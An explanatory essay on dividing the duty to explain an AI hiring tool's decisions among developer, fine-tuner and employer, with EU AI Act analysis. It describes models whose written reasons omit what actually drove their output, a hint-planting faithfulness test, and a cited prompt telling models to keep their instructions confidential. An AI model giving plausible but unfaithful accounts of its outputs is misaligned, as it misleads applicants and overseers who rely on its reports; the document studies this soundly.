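# Who Is Responsible for Honest AI Explanations Across the Model Supply Chain

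## Who is in the supply chain and what counts as an honest explanation

An AI supply chain is the set of organisations that together build, adapt and run an AI product. One company may gather the data, another train a model on it, a third adapt that model to a particular trade, and a fourth use it on real cases. Early machine learning happened inside single organisations, often with one researcher doing the whole job, according to *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025). Organisations have divided up the work over the past two decades, and much faster since 2022, when general-purpose language models let firms build products without training a model from scratch.

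People who use such a product, or are assessed by it, may want to know how it works and why it gave its result. A good answer may require facts from every company in the chain. Before anyone can divide the duty to give that answer, they need to know who the companies are, what each can know, and what would make the answer honest.

### The companies, the recruiter and the applicant

Suppose developer A trains a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other companies adapt or build on. Firm B fine-tunes it to screen job applications by training it further on a smaller set of data, several years of old applications with the recruiters' verdicts. Employer C subscribes to B's product and is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. A recruiter at C, the end user, sees each application next to a score and a few sentences of reasons that the model has written.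 D, the affected person, applies to C for a team leader post, gets a low score, and is rejected. D, who has never seen the software, writes to C to ask the reason for the rejection.

EU law assigns the same companies its own legal roles. For explanations, what each company can see and change matters first.

| Party | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| A, foundation model developer | The base model's weights and training data; A's own standing instructions to the model | The base model, including after B has built on it |
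| B, fine-tuner | Its fine-tuning data and its tests of the tuned model; the weights only if A releases them | The tuned model's behaviour; the interface, including which reasons appear on screen |
| C, deployer | Its own system prompt; the scores and reasons; D's case file | The system prompt; the cut-off score; how much its recruiters rely on the tool |
| Recruiter, end user | The score, the reasons and D's case file | The decision about D |
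| D, affected person | D's own application and C's reply | The next application |

B may never hold the weights, which are the numbers that store what a model has learned. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), the upstream firm usually supplies the base model and the computers for fine-tuning, while the downstream firm supplies its data and knowledge of the field. B can then query the model as often as it is willing to pay for, but cannot inspect its weights.

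The system prompt is another layer, made up of standing instructions that a deployer gives the model, such as "favour applicants with recent experience". The end user usually cannot read them. A may have placed its own instructions above C's, and B may have added some in between. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developer's instructions take precedence over the deployer's, and the deployer's over the user's, while most parties see only what they wrote themselves. In some chains nobody is well placed to read the full set. Asking the model is not a reliable way to find out, since some suppliers tell their models to refuse. The paper cites a prompt that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service suggested to deployers, which instructs the model to decline because its rules are confidential.

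The finished product is also hard to take apart. Hopkins and colleagues compare AI components to a blended soup and those of a conventional supply chain to Lego bricks. If the tuned model gives lower scores to people with gaps in their work history, the cause may be A's training data, B's old applications, or the two together. If some of B's old applications were already in A's training data, the model may be overconfident about applicants who resemble them. B would have no way of noticing the overlap, so it would not know to check for this. A can also change how B's product behaves by updating the base model, and B may be unable to reverse the change.

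### Three kinds of explanation

"Explanation" covers several things, and people in the industry mix them up. Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, interviewed 71 people at ten companies that develop or use large language models. Most of them used "transparency", "explainability" and "accountability" without clarifying what they meant until an interviewer asked. Of those interviewed, 53% wanted to know about decisions in the model's design and 47% wanted the system's rationale for an output, and no single document would meet both needs.

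Regulators and standards bodies make a similar distinction. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, separates process-based explanations, about how an organisation designed and governs its system, from outcome-based ones, about what happened in a particular decision. In a supply chain, it helps to divide process-based explanations further into those about the model and those about the product, because different companies write them for different readers.

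- **Documents about a model.** A publishes a model card, a short document stating the model's purpose, data, test results and limits. Its readers are firms like B. A wrote it before B's product existed, so it contains nothing about hiring at C.
- **Disclosures about a product.** B gives C a product sheet on what the screening tool does and how B tested it. C in turn puts a notice on its careers page that software scores applications. The ICO's guidance asks an organisation that has bought in a system, or parts of one, to include information about the outside providers, so C's notice should cover B's part in it.
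- **Reasons for one output.** C answers D's letter with the grounds for D's rejection.

A company can do well on one of these and fail on another. A could publish an excellent model card without helping D understand why the score was low. C could give D a correct reason for the rejection but fail to mention on its careers page that software was involved.

### Honest, accurate, faithful, plausible

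Suppose the tool's written reason for D's low score was "limited experience of leading a team", but the score was actually lowered by a two-year gap in employment on D's application. The recruiters whose verdicts B used had tended to mark such gaps down.

The sentence on the recruiter's screen is a self-explanation, a model's own statement of why it gave an output. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, judge such statements on two scales. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is, or how closely it matches human reasoning. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. The reason given for D is plausible, because a team leader ought to have led a team, but it is unfaithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) had already warned that demand for user-friendly explanations might make them more convincing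 but less faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues also give a structural reason to doubt self-explanations, arguing that a model writes them by the same process as any other text, without access to information about how it reached its answer.

Faithfulness is also separate from *accuracy*, meaning whether the decision was right. "The gap in employment lowered the score" would be a faithful explanation even if D were the best candidate and the score absurd. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US standards institute NIST, separates "explanation accuracy" from "decision accuracy" for this reason. Applicants most need a faithful explanation when they want to contest a bad decision.

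*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls speakers truthful if their statements match the facts, and honest if their statements match their own beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test for AI models, scores honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing that belief with the facts. Anyone can be honest in this sense, however little they know, but they may know too little to be truthful.

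A company that knows very little can give a false explanation without lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. By that definition, C's recruitment office does not lie when it copies "limited experience of leading a team" from the screen into its reply to D, because it believes the statement. B and A have not lied either, since B never saw D's application and A has never heard of C. D may still spend a year looking for experience that would not have changed the score.

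If honesty required only sincerity, C would do best never to check. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar loophole for AI systems. If a system is rewarded for saying something false and is required only to believe what it says, it has an incentive to acquire the false belief. The paper proposes a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of its time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard requires no proof of intent, and it extends naturally to companies if we ask what C had grounds to believe instead of what C believed. How much checking to expect of C and of B depends on how the duties are divided between them.

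A statement can also be true and well grounded but still mislead. Suppose A tested whether the base model's explanations were faithful and reported the good result in its model card. B then fine-tuned the model and wrote in its product sheet, "The underlying model's explanations passed a faithfulness test." The sentence is true, but B left out that the test came before the fine-tuning and that nobody has repeated it since, and C takes the sentence to be about the product it is buying. Philosophers call a true statement made to deceive a palter, and American courts speak of half-truths. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a case about what companies tell investors, the U.S. Supreme Court said that the antifraud rule at issue covers half-truths, which leave out "critical qualifying information", but not pure omissions, where the speaker says nothing and the silence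 has no special significance.

The distinction is also useful outside securities law. If B had left faithfulness out of its product sheet, it would not have misled anyone about it, but C would still have known too little. Honesty governs what a company says, while a duty to disclose something has to come from another source, such as a statute or a contract.

In a supply chain, an honest explanation is therefore one that its giver has adequate grounds to believe, that leaves out nothing that would change the recipient's view, and that states its limits. The last condition resembles the "knowledge limits" principle of Phillips and colleagues, which says that a system should flag cases it was not designed for or where its answers are unreliable. These conditions don't require C to send D an engineering report. Phillips and colleagues accept that a short explanation for a lay reader will drop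 detail that an expert would want. But C could have written that the software produced this reason and that C cannot confirm that the reason decided the score. D would probably find that unsatisfying, but it would be honest and D would know what to ask next.

### How to test faithfulness with a planted hint

Nobody can simply read a large model's weights to learn why it gave a particular answer, so one common test is to plant a cause on purpose and check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applies it to the chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer.

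1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer and its reasoning.
2. Pick one of the wrong options at random. Put the same question again with a hint that points to that option, for instance that a Stanford professor believes it is correct. Other hints take the form of a stray answer key in the question's metadata, or a claim that the model chose this option in an earlier conversation.
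3. Keep only the cases where the answer changed *and* moved to the hinted option. In those, the tester treats the hint as having influenced the answer.
4. Read the reasoning in those cases. If it acknowledges the hint, count it as faithful. If it argues for the new answer on other grounds and never mentions the hint, count it as unfaithful.

The score is the share of answers changed by the hint whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a hint changed 40 answers out of 100, and the reasoning acknowledged it in 30 of those, the score would be 75%. The 60 unchanged answers would not count. Step 4 takes some judgement, because a model can mention a hint in passing without having relied on it, so testers often have another model read the reasoning, with instructions to look for more than keywords.

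B or C could run a version of this test on the screening tool by submitting the same application twice, the second time with the line "A previous reviewer thought this candidate weak" added to the file. If the score drops and the written reasons are about team leadership, they omit what lowered the score. The test doesn't require access to the weights. It only requires the ability to change the input and see the output, and D can do neither.

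Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, and that even a missing comma can alter the output, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that the hint was responsible. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because it has to compress a vast, distributed computation into a few sentences, and the steps it does include may have played a real part in the answer. This is a serious objection about how models work, but it is a weaker defense of an explanation given to D. If the missing factor decided the outcome, knowing about it would change D's view, so the explanation fails as an honest one whether it is unfaithful or only incomplete.

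A good score also proves less than a bad one. It shows only that the model's explanations include the kinds of hints the tester planted, which do not cover an employment gap in a real application.

### The party that must explain is often not the party that knows

D's letter goes to C, because C made the decision. Hopkins and colleagues analyse almost the same situation, in which an employer has to explain the results of a hiring tool built from several firms' models. If C had its own model, it could make many small changes to D's application and see which ones changed the score. One popular method of this kind takes hundreds or thousands of queries for each model. C cannot test its suppliers' models this way without a huge increase in cost, so it has to base its explanation on the ones its suppliers provide.

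Suppliers may pass little information down the chain. Cobbe, Veale and Singh described an "accountability horizon", which *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises as companies' limited view of the chain beyond the firms they contract with. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that suppliers tend to keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely because of commercial confidentiality, and that a supplier may not realise it has created a risk. Several deployers also told Balayn and colleagues that they could not request the relevant information because they were unaware of the harms AI systems might cause.

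A lacks information too. It can inspect the weights but has never seen D's application or C's system prompt. C has both but cannot look inside the model. B could find out that its old applications penalised gaps in employment if it had a reason to check, but D has no contract with B and may not know that B exists.

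## Deciding which party should owe which duty

C, B and A each hold part of the answer to the one question in D's letter, and each has grounds to think the rest is somebody else's job. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible for it. Dennis Thompson wrote about the problem among public officials in 1980. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended it to computers, since organisations write most software and often build it from other organisations' components. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes the same dilution of responsibility among the teams inside one company and among the companies in a chain. For example, B's data team may blame B's interface team before anyone considers A's role.

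### Why it always seems to be somebody else's job

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI at start-ups, multinationals, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI systems could do harm, but almost always saw dealing with it as the job of someone else in the supply chain.

A researcher with a general method for optimising models worried only that people could abuse it, as they can any machine learning. Further down the supply chain, an engineer who had assembled a translation demo from existing components said he was not fully responsible for the framework he had built on, and put the final responsibility on the client who would deploy the service. Near the bottom of the chain, a technical lead at a firm making virtual reality software for defence clients was relieved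 that programme managers stood between him and the users. He had nobody further down the chain to hold responsible, so the responsibility passed to a colleague instead.

The sample is small and was recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts. The interviews record what engineers believe, which may differ from what their employers owe. But these beliefs matter, because an engineer at B who thinks faithfulness is A's concern won't test for it. The interviews also suggest what can help. Nearly half the participants brought up privacy laws or similar rules, which gave people at different companies a common point of reference. One engineer, who may have been the only person to look at the data, watched a client's videos of garment workers on fifteen-hour shifts and realised that the proposed system would report their breaks as idleness. Her team stalled until the client withdrew.

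The way companies sell AI makes the problem worse. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes supply chains run as services. Software vendors used to hand over a finished product, but an AI provider typically keeps the model on its own machines and returns a result for each input the customer sends. A therefore takes part in scoring every application, long after its sale to B. A's standard contract probably lets A change or withdraw the service and disclaim liability for what happens when the service is used.

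A's control extends further than its knowledge because it can see only part of the chain, a limit called the accountability horizon. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a company that doesn't know who will want an account from it may also not know which records to keep. So when D writes to C, the record needed to answer the letter may never have been created.

### Five reasons to give a company a duty

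The most obvious reason to make a company responsible for disclosing a fact is that the company knows it. Nobody can honestly state what they have no grounds to believe, and companies learn many facts through their work without extra effort. A knows what it trained the model on, and B knows whose verdicts it used. The criterion must also cover what a company could easily find out, so that companies can't avoid the duty by staying ignorant.

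Control matters because an explanation may reveal a fault that somebody has to fix. If C learns that the tool penalises gaps in employment, it can lower its cut-off score or stop using the tool, but only B can retrain it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto end users, which can weaken risk management when those users lack practical control.

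The cost of checking also matters, because hundreds of products may use the same foundation model, and one test by A costs less than hundreds of tests by firms like B. New York's highest court applied similar reasoning to cars in 1916 in MacPherson v. Buick, a case Brown (2023) recalls in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The court held that Buick could not sell a car without putting its components through "ordinary and simple tests". Neither the buyer nor the dealer had much insight into how Buick made the car. Another manufacturer had supplied the faulty wheel, so the duty fell on the company that assembled the car, which is roughly B's position.

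A fourth reason is that the company deals directly with the recipient. D can write only to C. C can also explain the decision in terms D will understand, learn if D finds the explanation confusing, and reconsider the decision. A rule that sent applicants to A would fail most of them, because they would not know A was involved.

Finally, some people would also consider who profits. Brown cites a proposal for "cooperative responsibility" on online platforms, under which economic and social gains count alongside capacity, resources and knowledge. If a company earns money whenever the tool scores an applicant, it seems fair that it should pay part of the cost of explaining the scores. Cobbe and colleagues also point to incentives, since a provider can keep earning from queries that may be unlawful if the law holds only its customers to account. But profit is a better guide to who should pay for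 explanations than to who should give them, because A learns nothing about D by earning money from D's application.

These criteria can conflict when we apply them to a particular fact. Nobody yet knows that the employment gap lowered D's score. B could easily find out and could retrain the tool, but C deals with D directly, and all three companies gain from the tool's use. The criteria also conflict over the fact that the base model's written reasons often omit what drove its answer. A can test for this once for all its customers, which takes the least work, but B has since fine-tuned the model, so A's test doesn't cover the version C uses.

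*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while keeping the regulated user primarily responsible. It also cites Fraser and Suzor's argument that coherent accountability requires one party to have knowledge and control at the same time. In D's case, no single company has both for every relevant fact.

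### Where the main proposals put the weight

In October 2022, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, Access Now and other European civil society groups wrote an open letter against shifting the obligations entirely onto downstream companies. Brown reports that they argued these companies lack the skills and access to change a model, and that any failure in the foundation reappears in the products built on it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) makes the related argument that developers should warn users that a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful and should build more faithful models, because the problem is now well known and therefore foreseeable. Warning users takes little effort, and only A can improve the base model.

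Putting most of the duty upstream is a problem because A can't see what happens downstream. A can warn everyone that models sometimes give false reasons, but D can't learn from that warning whether this tool gave a false reason in this case. The civil society groups seem to have recognised this limit, since they thought downstream companies were best placed to handle human oversight, documentation for the specific use and additional testing for accuracy.

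The UK Information Commissioner's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI* places primary responsibility on the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Here the controller is C, which must ensure that the system can produce an appropriate explanation for D, even though C bought it from B. If the system can't produce one, C may need a second model alongside it that can.

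The best argument for this rule is that C chose the tool. An employer that must answer for a tool's explanations has a reason to ask about them before buying, and unlike D, it can refuse to buy. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made a similar argument to the US government, saying that regulators should focus on operators because they make the most important decisions about how algorithms affect society.

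The main objection is that C may owe more than it can deliver. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that such rules make users liable for risks they can neither understand nor control. C could demand the missing information by contract, but B may refuse, and C would only think to ask for a new test if it knew that fine-tuning can make explanations less faithful. The EU's top court has identified a similar gap in protection for credit scoring, where the lender dealing with the customer may not have the information that the scoring agency holds.

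The ICO is reviewing its guidance after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but it seems unlikely to relieve employers of responsibility. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance*, the regulator wants candidates to understand when an employer is using automation and how accurate the tool is. General information and a reference to a supplier's privacy policy are not enough.

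BSA, a trade group for software companies, wants responsibilities to fit each company's role. Its June 2026 paper, *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, distinguishes developers, who know how they built a model, from integrators, who know what they changed, and deployers, who know how they use the result. The practical argument for this approach is that a company can't carry out a duty that depends on information it doesn't have. BSA cites privacy law as a precedent because it separates controllers from processors, which handle data on a controller's instructions.

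Cobbe and colleagues give reason to be wary of that precedent. They report that AI providers typically describe themselves in contracts as processors, which have fewer duties, even where they use customers' data to improve their own services. If a company can choose its role, it can largely choose its duties. Dividing duties by role also leaves a gap, because A could describe its training accurately, B could list its changes, and C could handle complaints properly without anyone testing whether the reason on the recruiter's screen was the real one.

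The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public how to make AI accountable. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) reports that many commenters wanted accountability to cover a system's whole life, with each company responsible according to its role. This fits how AI products change, since B's fine-tuning may reduce a danger in A's model or make it worse, and some risks appear only in use. NTIA also wants developers to tell deployers the intended uses, and deployers to report back their refinements and the actual effects. If A updates the base model in March, the test B ran in January no longer supports B's product sheet.

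NTIA left the details of who owes the new test to be worked out elsewhere. The duty should last as long as the system does, but if every party owes it all the time, we return to the problem of many hands, in which it is hard to hold any one party responsible.

Brown proposes that regulators mandate the flow of information between developers and downstream companies. Model cards and audits would inform the downstream companies, developers would notify them of updates, and the companies would report faults back to developers. Brown gives four principles for assigning responsibilities: transparency, incentives, efficacy (who is best placed to act) and accountability through contracts. The argument for compulsion is mostly about bargaining power. A small employer has little chance of negotiating special terms with a large developer, but a regulator can require the same disclosures for every customer.

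Brown concedes that making information available doesn't mean anyone will act on it, so regulation also needs incentives and penalties. A British regulator may struggle to enforce its rules against a developer abroad. It would also have to require the right information. C could receive a complete and accurate form that covers only the size of the training data and still not know whether the tool's reasons are faithful.

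### Duties of result and duties to disclose, test and pass on

Much of this disagreement comes from treating the duty to explain as a single duty. A duty of result is met only if the recipient gets an honest explanation, however hard the company tried. Other duties require the company to take a particular action: disclose what it knows, test for what it doesn't know, or pass on what it received from a supplier. The ICO's rule for C is close to a duty of result. Most of the other proposals concern the actions that would allow C to meet that rule, so several of them could apply at once.

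British financial regulation already works somewhat like this. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* explains that the Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource IT to make sure their suppliers disclose material developments, cooperate with the regulator and give access to relevant data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms, so a duty on customers got information from companies that the rule did not directly bind. Such a duty may work less well for C, since an ordinary employer has less bargaining power than a bank. The paper also says AI suppliers will probably resist such terms for agents, AI systems that act on their own, because agents' behaviour is so hard to predict.

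Neither a duty of result nor a duty to perform specific acts is enough alone. If C owes D a result but nobody owes C any information, C will be tempted to guess. If every company owes only specific acts, they could all comply and D could still receive a false reason. A duty of result must also require the explanation to have some content. "We cannot confirm why your score was low" may be honest, but if that were always enough, C could buy the most opaque tool on the market and send everyone the same letter.

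Hopkins and colleagues show that errors can compound when each company builds its explanation on its suppliers' explanations. A company that passes on a supplier's result therefore needs to include the result's limits, including which version of the model the supplier tested and when. B left out those details when it repeated A's faithfulness result in its product sheet.

### If the components blend, can anyone owe a separate duty?

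Hopkins and colleagues compare AI components to a blended soup, which suggests an objection to dividing duties between parties at all. If different combinations of training data and fine-tuning could have produced the same tool, nobody can tell from the finished tool how much of its behaviour came from A and how much from B. Dividing responsibility between them would then be arbitrary.

This makes it hard to say that B caused 70% of D's low score, but it matters much less for duties to disclose and test, which depend on what each company did and can find out. B can disclose that it trained the tool on past recruiters' verdicts without knowing how much of the score they account for.

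B can partly separate its own influence from the base model's, even after the two have blended. It could give the base model and the tuned model the same set of applications, with and without gaps in employment. If only the tuned model marks down applications with gaps, B would know that its fine-tuning introduced the penalty and that it should look there for a remedy. The test wouldn't show that B's data was the whole cause, because the penalty might also depend on something the base model had learned.

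Hopkins and colleagues also found that upstream choices can leave a "footprint" on the product even when the property they aimed for has disappeared. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, applying a fairness requirement to the base models and then fine-tuning them. Fine-tuning could undo the requirement, but the stronger the requirement had been, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in the tuned models. These were small models that sorted photographs of birds, and the researchers could vary the base model at will, which B cannot do. A footprint also shows only that A's choice had an effect, not how much it contributed to one applicant's score.

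Some suppliers can be left out of the analysis. Cobbe and colleagues suggest concentrating on the parts of a chain that are key to its outcomes, rather than parts a company could swap without affecting those outcomes. For example, the firm that stores B's files probably owes D no explanation.

### Five things D might be told

*Transparency as Answerability* (2026) points out that when a law divides obligations between organisations, it also divides the questions people can ask and the information available to answer them. Duties are therefore easier to assign one statement at a time. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces how information passes under the EU AI Act from the model's developer to the software supplier, then to the human resources department and finally to the applicant. The table follows the same route and applies the five criteria, regardless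 of what any particular country's law requires.

| What D might be told | Who knows it | Who must pass it on | Who must verify it | Who must say it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Software scored your application and a recruiter made the decision." | C | Nobody, as C already has the facts | C, by checking how often recruiters depart from the score | C |
| "Your score was low because you have limited experience of leading a team." | Nobody yet; the model wrote it | B to C, with B's test results for reasons of this kind | C, by changing that part of D's application and scoring it again | C, only if the check supports it |
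| "A two-year gap in your work history lowered your score." | Nobody until someone tests for it | B to C, if B finds the pattern | B, across many applications; C, on D's own | C |
| "The tool marks down gaps because earlier recruiters did." | Nobody yet; B has the data to find out | A to B, any similar tendency in the base model; B to C, its findings | B, by examining the old verdicts and comparing the base and tuned models | C, citing B |
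| "The tool's written reasons do not always match what moved the score." | A, for the base model; B, for the tuned model once it has tested it | A to B, then B to C | B, after fine-tuning and after each update | B, on the recruiter's screen; C, to D |

C could get the statement about the recruiter wrong, even though it looks like the easy one. Inside Privacy reports that many employers told the ICO that their recruitment tools supported human decisions, while the regulator's evidence suggested that humans were often not meaningfully involved. C should check what its recruiters do before it tells D that a recruiter made the decision.

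The two explanations of D's low score could both be true. C can test each by editing D's application and scoring each version several times. This takes only a few queries, far fewer than explaining the model's behaviour in general would take. If adding leadership experience barely changes the score and closing the gap raises it sharply, C has enough evidence to tell D about the gap and should not repeat the reason shown on the screen.

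C can do all of this without B's help if the product lets it resubmit an edited application. C cannot find out why the tool penalises gaps, because B holds the old applications and the verdicts on them. If B refuses to examine them, C can still honestly tell D that the gap lowered the score and that C doesn't know why. That gives D something specific to contest, but the next applicant with a gap will still get too low a score until B retrains the tool or C stops relying on it.

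## Working out each company's role and duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024 and amended in July 2026, gives each company in the supply chain a role with its own duties. Companies operating in the EU therefore can't divide those duties in whatever way they find fairest. A company's role depends mainly on what it does, so B can't escape its duties by calling itself a mere technical helper in its contract with C. A company can hold several roles at once, and it can change role without noticing.

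### Five questions, in order

1. **Is there a general-purpose AI model?** This is the Act's term for a model that can competently perform many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products, which covers most foundation models. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for model providers add a rule of thumb: training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, and the model can generate language, images or video. A's model qualifies, so A is the provider of a general-purpose AI model even if nobody ever uses it for hiring.
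2. **Is there a high-risk AI system?** A model becomes part of a system once somebody gives it an interface and a use. A system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products (or is such a product itself), or if its intended purpose appears in Annex III of the Act. That list includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so it covers B's screening tool.
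3. **Who is the system's provider?** The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Here that is B. B is also a downstream provider, because it builds its system around a model.
4. **Who deploys it?** C does, because it uses the tool under its own authority. The recruiter acts for C and has no separate role. D is an affected person, with rights but no duties.
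5. **Has anyone changed role?** The companies need to ask this again whenever somebody rebrands the tool, retrains it or puts it to a new use.

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, including those that perform a preparatory task. B's tool doesn't qualify, even if it only prepares the ground for a recruiter's decision, because the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants' suitability from their personal data is profiling. The European Commission set out its interpretation in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), the draft could make the exemption narrower than many providers expect.

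A general-purpose assistant is hard to classify when employees start using it for hiring. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that licenses such an assistant for all its staff. The HR department still ranks candidates by hand, but some of its employees use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. It is unclear whether this use makes the assistant a high-risk system and the company its provider. Schnurr worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers. But if the threshold is too high, an applicant could miss out on a job because a summary left out her best qualification, and have no right to an explanation because the assistant didn't count as high-risk.

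The provider classifies its own system, and a mistake affects everyone further down the chain. If B wrongly treats its tool as exempt, it will give C no instructions for use, and C will see no reason to explain anything to D. The lawyer Horion, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, makes the same point about the "downstream implications" of classification. National market surveillance authorities can correct a wrong classification, but only once they know about it.

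### What each role has to explain

The Act has no single duty to explain. It has several, which together cover most of the route from A to D.

| Article | Who owes the duty | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53, with Annex XII | A | B | Documents on the model's capabilities and limitations |
| 13 | B | C | Instructions for use, including how to interpret the output |
| 14 | B | C's recruiters | A design that lets them understand, question and override the output |
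| 26 | C | D and C's own staff | Competent oversight, use as instructed, and notice to D |
| 50 | B | Anyone who converses with the tool | Notice that they are dealing with AI |
| 86 | C | D | An explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 53 requires A to give companies that plan to build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum that A must provide, and the list has no item on whether the model's explanations are faithful. B could still argue that it needs to know this to have a good understanding of the model's limitations.

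Most of what C learns about the tool has to come from B. *Article 13* of the AI Act, as published online by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires B to design the tool so that C can interpret its output and use it appropriately. B must also supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must cover the tool's accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. Where applicable, they must describe the tool's technical capabilities for explaining its output and give C the information it needs to interpret that output.

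Suppose B's instructions describe the sentences on the recruiter's screen as "the reasons for the score". If those sentences often leave out factors that affected the score, the instructions are incorrect, and B has breached Article 13 even if B believed they were correct. This requirement that instructions be correct is the closest the Act comes to requiring faithful explanations. But Article 13 does not expressly require B to test whether its explanations are faithful, and the words "where applicable" leave room for a tool that offers no reasons, as long as C can still interpret the score.

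Article 14, on human oversight, requires B to build the tool so that a recruiter can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and disregard or reverse a score. The recruiter must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. A plausible but false reason undermines this oversight, because a recruiter who reads "limited experience of leading a team" has no cause to check whether the tool was reacting to the gap in D's employment.

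C also has duties as the deployer. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If C has reason to think that the tool endangers people's fundamental rights even when recruiters use it as instructed, C must tell B and the authorities and suspend use of the tool. C must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. After that, an applicant who asks about their score may find that nobody has a record of it.

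Article 26 also requires C to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Without that notice, D might never think to ask about software. Employers who use such a system in the workplace have a separate duty to inform workers and their representatives.

The European Commission summarises providers' transparency obligations under Article 50 as designing systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with AI, and marking AI-generated content so that machines can detect it. If B added a chatbot that interviewed applicants, B would have to make sure that D knew it was a chatbot, but this duty wouldn't require B to explain what the chatbot concluded.

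### D's right to an explanation

Only Article 86 gives D a right to ask for reasons. That right depends on four conditions, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*.

- The deployer took a decision about the person.
- It did so on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
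- The person considers that this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

D can then obtain from C "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law, mainly data protection law, does not already provide it, and other laws can restrict it.

The wording doesn't settle how much C has to explain. Suppose C replies, "Our software scored your application 41, and our recruiter rejected everyone below 60." This covers the tool's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, since the recruiter looked at nothing else, but it doesn't help D contest the score. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to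 challenge decisions effectively. This seems the better reading, because an explanation that gives D nothing to challenge is hardly "meaningful". On that reading, C would have to say that the employment gap lowered the score, and the false reason about leadership would mislead D about what to challenge.

C may not be able to give such an explanation, and the Act provides little help. Article 86 places the duty to explain on the deployer alone. Article 13 requires B to make the tool transparent enough for both companies to meet their duties in Section 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. B's instructions describe the tool in general, and no article expressly requires B to help C find out why one applicant scored 41. C should therefore write that help into its contract before it buys the tool.

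Enforcement is also weaker here. The Act sets maximum fines for breaching certain articles, including Articles 26 and 50 but not Article 86. The penalty C risks by ignoring D's letter therefore depends largely on what each member state adopts.

### Three ways to become the provider

The heavier duties can fall on C instead of B. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of three things.

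- **It puts its own name or trademark on the system.** If C rebrands B's tool as its own recruitment software, C becomes the provider. The two companies may still agree by contract to allocate the obligations differently.
- **It makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk.** This could happen if C retrained the tool on its own personnel files.
- **It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.** An employer does this if it takes a general-purpose assistant and sets it up to rank applicants.

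If a high-risk AI system is a safety component of a regulated product and reaches the market under the product manufacturer's name, the manufacturer is the system's provider.

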